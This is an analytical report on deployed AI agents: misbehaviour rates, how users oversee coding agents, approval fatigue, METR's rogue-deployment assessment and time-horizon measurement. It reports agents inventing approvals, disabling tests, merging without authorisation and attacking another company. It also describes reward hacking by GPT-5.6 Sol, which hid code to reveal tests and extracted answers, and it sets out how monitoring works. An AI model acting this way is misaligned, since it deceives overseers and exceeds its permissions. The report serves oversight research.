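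A rate of 2% is 400 times as high as one in 20,000, but the two studies counted different things and drew their sessions from different places. An agent that invents an approval has done something severe by the second study's standard, yet it may be far from scheming. With a sample of 8,600, chance alone would shift a 2% rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so most of the gap must come from the definitions and the choice of sessions. The 2% figure is more useful to someone who relies on an agent's account of its own work, because it measures false accounts directly. OpenAI's low figure is also weak evidence about its test runs, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

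Anthropic published a third set of rates, from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety system had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. When users approved commands by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, where an automated check replaces most permission prompts, the figure was 2.4%.

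The rates for all sessions must be far lower. If the system flagged one session in 1,000, for example, 6.3% of flagged sessions would be about 6 in every 100,000 sessions. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first consists of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine the calls only individually.

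The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product itself contributed.

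Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because people who trusted the agent from the start are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Users also interrupted mostly to get the job done. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention, but not necessarily to whether a command was dangerous.

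Claude Code also often stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

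Even a small share of calls can add up over a long session. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one such action in 100 calls would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Real calls are not independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share of sessions with an irreversible call is likely lower. Many irreversible actions are also what the user wanted. A Claude model made all these classifications from limited context and could not distinguish real financial trades from simulated ones or determine whether a person would review the result later.

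Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in medicine or finance. The averages are also becoming outdated, because in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, so many users no longer start by approving each action.

### What software developers check and what they skip

Usage logs record that a user approved something but not what the user looked at before approving it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee their coding agents. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. Twelve developers used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

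Much of the checking happened before the agent wrote any code. Some developers kept detailed instruction files or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and revised it several times. They also divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, because an agent left to fill in the gaps might make a technical decision that conflicted with one it had made hours earlier.

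Afterwards the developers compared the new code with the old and ran tests. How closely they checked it depended on what the code was for. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how it behaved. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Developers rarely watched the agent while it was working. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Watching seemed unnecessary for small tasks, which finished quickly. Developers noticed trouble mainly through crude signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

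Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that made reviewing manageable:

- treating the agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done
- accepting passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas the developer did not know

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if both agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

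These shortcuts are reasonable ways to save time, since a developer who checked everything might gain little from using an agent. But the first fails if the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails if the agent has disabled a test, as some did in the 8,600 coding sessions. One developer was willing to stop reading code once the tests were good enough, but only if a person reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

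The study cannot show how common these habits are. It covers a few heavy users, mostly at one wealthy company, who were giving agents fairly small tasks in mid-2025. Less experienced users would probably find it harder to check agents' work, as Dhanorkar and colleagues expect. Agents have also since taken on much longer jobs, and reviewing only the final result is riskier when it comes from hours of unobserved work.

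### Why approval becomes routine

Anthropic commissioned an experiment on what happens when people approve one command after another. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

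Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Repetition is the most likely explanation. If a developer saw 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a dangerous prompt would arrive about every ten working days. At the testers' refusal rate, the developer would refuse one about every 74 working days. Approving without reading would almost always be harmless, so the developer would have little chance to learn from mistakes.

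People seem to review an agent's requests more carefully when it asks for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of this difference is not due to vigilance, since a user may dislike a safe plan. Still, it fits the interviews, where developers described putting much of their effort into planning. Many users also turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

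The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may understate how often a real user would refuse. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests do not keep users safe, but pointed out that the automated check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

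### What companies disclose about safety

Businesses choosing an agent depend largely on what its maker publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, and was still the latest edition on the index's website in June 2026. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four entries drew substantive comments.

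Eight fields for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. More than half of these were blank.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only four agents had a system card that described the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because changing the scaffold can greatly alter how often the same model oversteps. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

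A company with a blank field in the index may have tested its agent and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, so the index cannot show which agents are safest. They also left out agents that can only write code. The index does show how little a customer could check. Makers of business agents often published security certificates, but these cover how a company protects data, not whether its agent stays within a task.

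### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, with more access than a customer could get. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited chain of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

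METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

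METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

In assessing agents' motives, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to tests of how readily models misbehave or to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment such as the blackmail scenario, so its conclusion doesn't depend on them.

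The report assesses what was plausible and does not estimate a probability. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's message-board agents in July partly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, since they organised themselves and attacked another company without permission. But OpenAI had launched them itself, and they made no lasting escape.

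METR discloses limits on its independence. The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could have withdrawn without the public knowing until it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response.

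METR also needs good relations with the companies and says this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. This makes the finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment more credible, because the companies had no reason to want it published. The reassuring finding that such a deployment would not be robust depends more on METR having seen everything that mattered.

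METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, its home page showed no second Frontier Risk Report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one later exercise, from August to October 2026. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research at that one company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

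### Software maintainers

Agents affect some people who never chose to use them. The maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes to accept, may have more to read when agents help others write more code. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Sarkar in which organisations that used Cursor's coding agent merged 26% more changes than those that did not. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users in auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more changes.

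These figures measure the number of changes, not the hours people spend reviewing them. The interviews suggest that reviewing could add considerable work, because developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own. When they asked for a correction, they also felt they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Employees who use an agent get some benefit in return for this work, but volunteers who receive the finished code may get none.

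The link to agents is fairly direct when an agent submits the change itself, as did the one that publicly attacked the volunteer who rejected its code. The link is much weaker for an overall rise in submissions, because people can submit a chatbot's code under their own names. Agents can also bypass reviewers completely, as some did in the 8,600 sessions by merging changes without authorisation.

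### Automated web traffic

Website owners have a similar problem identifying the agents that visit their sites. Of the 30 agents in the index, only seven have published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

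Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant and need not follow these rules. The argument is reasonable for a single page that a user requested, but less so for an agent that opens hundreds of pages to answer one question. The network company Cloudflare documented Perplexity crawlers that did not identify themselves and used generic signatures to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

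Nobody can reliably calculate agents' share of web traffic as long as some agents look like human visitors. Counts of all automated visits don't measure it either, because they include search engines and programs that collect training data for AI models. Agents are easier to identify in unusual cases such as the German wiki, where the content of the edits showed that agents had made them.

### Loss of skill

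Developers who delegate their coding to agents may lose some of their ability to code. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a good deal of time working out how the agent's code worked in order to make a very small change, such as a different font size. Several interviewees described their understanding of agent-written code as shallow or said that it took longer to check.

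The study excluded tools that only complete a line of code, so this effect comes from agents. But it is not yet a loss of skill. A developer would also struggle with a colleague's code, and could still be as good a programmer as before. To measure a loss, researchers would have to test the same people without their agents over time, or compare them with similar people who had never used one. Such a test is worth running because the developers interviewed were spending less time writing code and more time planning and reviewing it.

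### Employment

Usage records give only indirect evidence about jobs. In the sample of tool calls that Anthropic studied in early 2026, customer service, sales, finance and every other field outside software engineering each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Programming is therefore the field where agents were most likely to have affected employment by then. However, the sample probably overstates programming's lead, because a coding task involves many calls in a row.

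These figures concern agents specifically, but a tool call does not show whether the agent replaced a worker, helped one, or did something that no company would have paid a person to do. Employment totals measure jobs, but they combine the effect of agents with those of chatbots and of companies cutting costs in other ways. The interviews with developers show that agents can change what a job consists of, but not whether jobs were lost, because the researchers spoke only to people who were using agents at work.

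## Measurements of how fast agents are improving

Usage records and incident reports describe particular agents, which newer ones may replace within months. Measuring the pace of improvement requires giving successive agents the same test, on a scale they won't reach the top of as they improve. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that an agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

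### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

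The agent then tries each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance *p* of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

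For example, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's time horizons for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has a *β* of about 1.37 and predicts that the model will succeed on 91% of ten-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks.

### What a time horizon does not mean

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does a long run show that an agent has a long horizon. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could have split the work between them. An agent can also run for a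 long time because it is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

The same paper describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. No measure of task length distinguishes these two actions from the other 96, though they are the ones that matter for assessing side effects.

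METR's human completion times also come from people who have never seen the project before, working on self-contained tasks. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon may represent less than a day of that employee's work.

The horizon also doesn't measure how much text a model can take in at once or how much a system remembers between sessions. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers use "long-horizon" for all three. A model with a short context can work through a long task if its scaffold keeps summarising earlier work.

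### Doubling times

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
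|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A doubling time of *d* days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) a year. METR rounds 196 days to seven months. A full seven months would give 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with roughly sevenfold for the trend since 2023. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and about 48 hours at the faster one.

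METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or roughly fivefold to elevenfold growth a year. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks, since part of the speed-up came from new tasks that lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI, based on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models. A model that gets past the two-minute tasks will therefore soon manage the 30-minute ones, and its time horizon will rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. The best models crossed this range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the very fast growth since 2024 probably reflects the tasks rather than gains in ability.

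It can't all be due to the tasks, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch, at 60 minutes on the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later and reached 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

The newest measurements are consistent with the earlier trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times the horizon METR had measured for Opus 4.5 less than a year before. The two figures come from different sets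 of tasks, so the match with the earlier trend is only rough.

### Running out of long tasks

METR enlarged its test set because the old tasks had become too easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. When an agent passes nearly all of them, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In February 2026, METR estimated this time horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

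In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had just tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a result of "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

METR also had few human timings for tasks this long. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so the most newsworthy horizons depend mostly on guesses about how long people would take. Timings are hard to collect because a single attempt at a 20-hour task takes half a week of a professional's time, and the person may fail.

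Errors in METR's estimates of human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same because the ratios between horizons would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with various assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

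If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured trend would understate how fast agents improved. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The shape of the curve is another source of error. METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Changing the scaffold mattered less. When METR moved its tests to different software, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270 minutes, well within the margin of error.

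### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

Reward hacking makes the measurement even harder. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later attacked Hugging Face, than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

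The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is 24 times the 11.3-hour one, a difference of about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

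Counting a run as a failure when the agent cheated can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives credit for work the agent did not do. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

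OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured horizon depends partly on how well the testers closed off shortcuts.

### Small errors over many steps

A simple model shows how a modest gain in reliability can produce a large gain in task length. Suppose that an agent has a chance *ε* of making a fatal mistake at each step, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is

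(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Setting this to one half gives

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 0.69/*ε*

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 138. On a test of single steps, its score would rise only from 99% to 99.5%, which few people would notice.

| Error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
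|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

As the last column shows, an agent said to do "week-long tasks" may be reliable only on much shorter ones. If this model is right, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to ten steps. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

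The model fits METR's early explanation of its results. METR wrote in 2025 that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single action. The model also shows why correcting mistakes is as useful as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects half of those mistakes, its fatal error rate is 0.5%, and its horizon is twice as long as if it corrected none.

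Repairs and better training methods probably account for much of the growth, because scale alone would require a very large amount of compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. No company can increase its compute that much every four months.

### Whether the error rate is constant

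The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have something like a half-life, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. A constant rate implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80% horizon of 17.7 minutes, close to the 20 that METR reported.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his 2026 conclusion that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". On this view, an agent that survives the early steps has probably understood the task and is likely to finish. The table above would then understate how well agents do on long tasks.

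Zhao shows that METR's curve cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If half of all tasks have a constant error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half have a constant rate of 5%, 49% of runs fail in the first 50 steps. Nearly all of those failures are on hard tasks, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones, and only 11% of them fail in the next 50 steps. The failure rate appears to drop sharply, even though no agent became more reliable during a run.

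METR's own data contain a mixture of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have passed all six on only one task in 64. Retrying a failed task will therefore often waste a user's time.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the error rate is constant within each task, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, that implies that the error rate rises during a task.

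But Zhao also identifies a weak point in this reasoning, which is the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are only as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued. Three more experiments had the same result. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 steps to 96 lowered the success rate on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points.

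Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more steps made little difference by itself. Errors also became more frequent as runs went on. In the first experiment, the success rate over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than the first 24 steps would predict if the error rate had stayed constant.

These are small models doing sums, which is very different from a leading agent debugging a program, and other experiments have had milder results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites one in which early mistakes raised the later error rate of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, while Qwen3 with reasoning switched on was still fairly stable at turn 100. The evidence is good enough to reject a single constant error rate for all agents and tasks. It doesn't establish whether the rate usually rises or falls, so the simple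 model can't reliably predict how an agent will do on a task ten times longer than those it has passed.

### Other measures of pace

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so they don't show whether agents have improved as quickly at other work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the start. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

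This is a very large improvement, but how large depends on the measure. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell by about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The success rate can't keep multiplying like this, since another factor of 2.5 would take it past 100%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any bounded score must flatten out as it nears its maximum, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. A time horizon has no upper limit, so a chart of scores can show progress stalling while a chart of time horizons for the same agents shows it continuing rapidly.

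Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that there is no good scale for AI ability. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance as going from 20 hours to 40. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. The objection defeats claims that intelligence is "growing exponentially", but it is much weaker against the claim that agents now finish jobs they used to fail, which is the claim that matters for most worries about side effects.

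ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed to be hard for AI, in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Agents are also getting better at work that speeds up AI development. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, faster than METR's time horizon has grown, but this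 trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks.

Agents are growing in number as well as ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months. Much of the gain came from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Capacity doesn't measure how well agents work, but it limits how many can run at once. As it grows, harms such as overloaded websites could get worse even if agents stopped improving.

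METR has also tried to measure how far AI is accelerating its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If so, forecasts based on past doubling times could underestimate future progress. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and readers have no way to choose between them.

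### Tidy tasks and untidy work

The most serious objection to these measurements is that the tasks are too tidy. METR's horizon tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and results that someone has to judge. In 2025, METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check.

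Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own employees' use of AI to estimate the gap between METR's trend and real work. By his estimate, extrapolating METR's trend gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides narrows the gap to a factor of 33. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies.

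Naam's comparison also has problems. He had to convert scores on a general index of ability into time horizons that METR had not measured directly. He also reports the criticism that some real requests are impossible for any agent. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon by almost three quarters if its error rate is constant. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

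This could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The slower growth that Naam found is harder to explain by impossible requests, because a steady share of them would shorten the horizon in both June and October. However, the record covers only four months at one company.

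One likely reason for the gap is how developers train agents. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in those two subjects. It found no clear speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that allows no external tools, but there was too little early data on that test to be sure.

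For its November update, METR directly tested models on work that needs judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

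Any single time horizon is misleading because agents' abilities are so uneven. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent may therefore be able to write a week's worth of code but be no better at judging which files to leave alone than it was on much shorter jobs.

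## Whether safeguards keep up with agents

An agent can get better at its job without becoming easier to test, watch or contain. The argument that speed is itself a danger has four premises: agents' abilities grow faster than tests, oversight, security and law can adapt; people understand a failure only after stronger agents exist; agents that do AI research may speed progress further; and any developer that waits for its safeguards to catch up is at a competitive disadvantage.

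A rough calculation shows why delay matters. If a safeguard takes *L* days to design and install, and the length of task that agents can manage doubles every *d* days, then by the time the safeguard is ready that length has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which makes the factor 2.6 after six months and 6.9 after a year. At the slower rate since 2019, it is 1.9 and 3.6. The formula overstates the problem for a safeguard that works whatever the agent's ability, such as an unplugged network cable, and understates it for one that can fail all at once, such as a test that agents learn to recognise.

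### Monitoring and security

The first premise would be doubtful if developers' safeguards regularly stopped new kinds of misbehaviour at the first attempt. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the company mainly monitored internal use and its largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a replacement system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If it flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot rule that out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The system takes about 20% as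 much computing power as the models it monitors.

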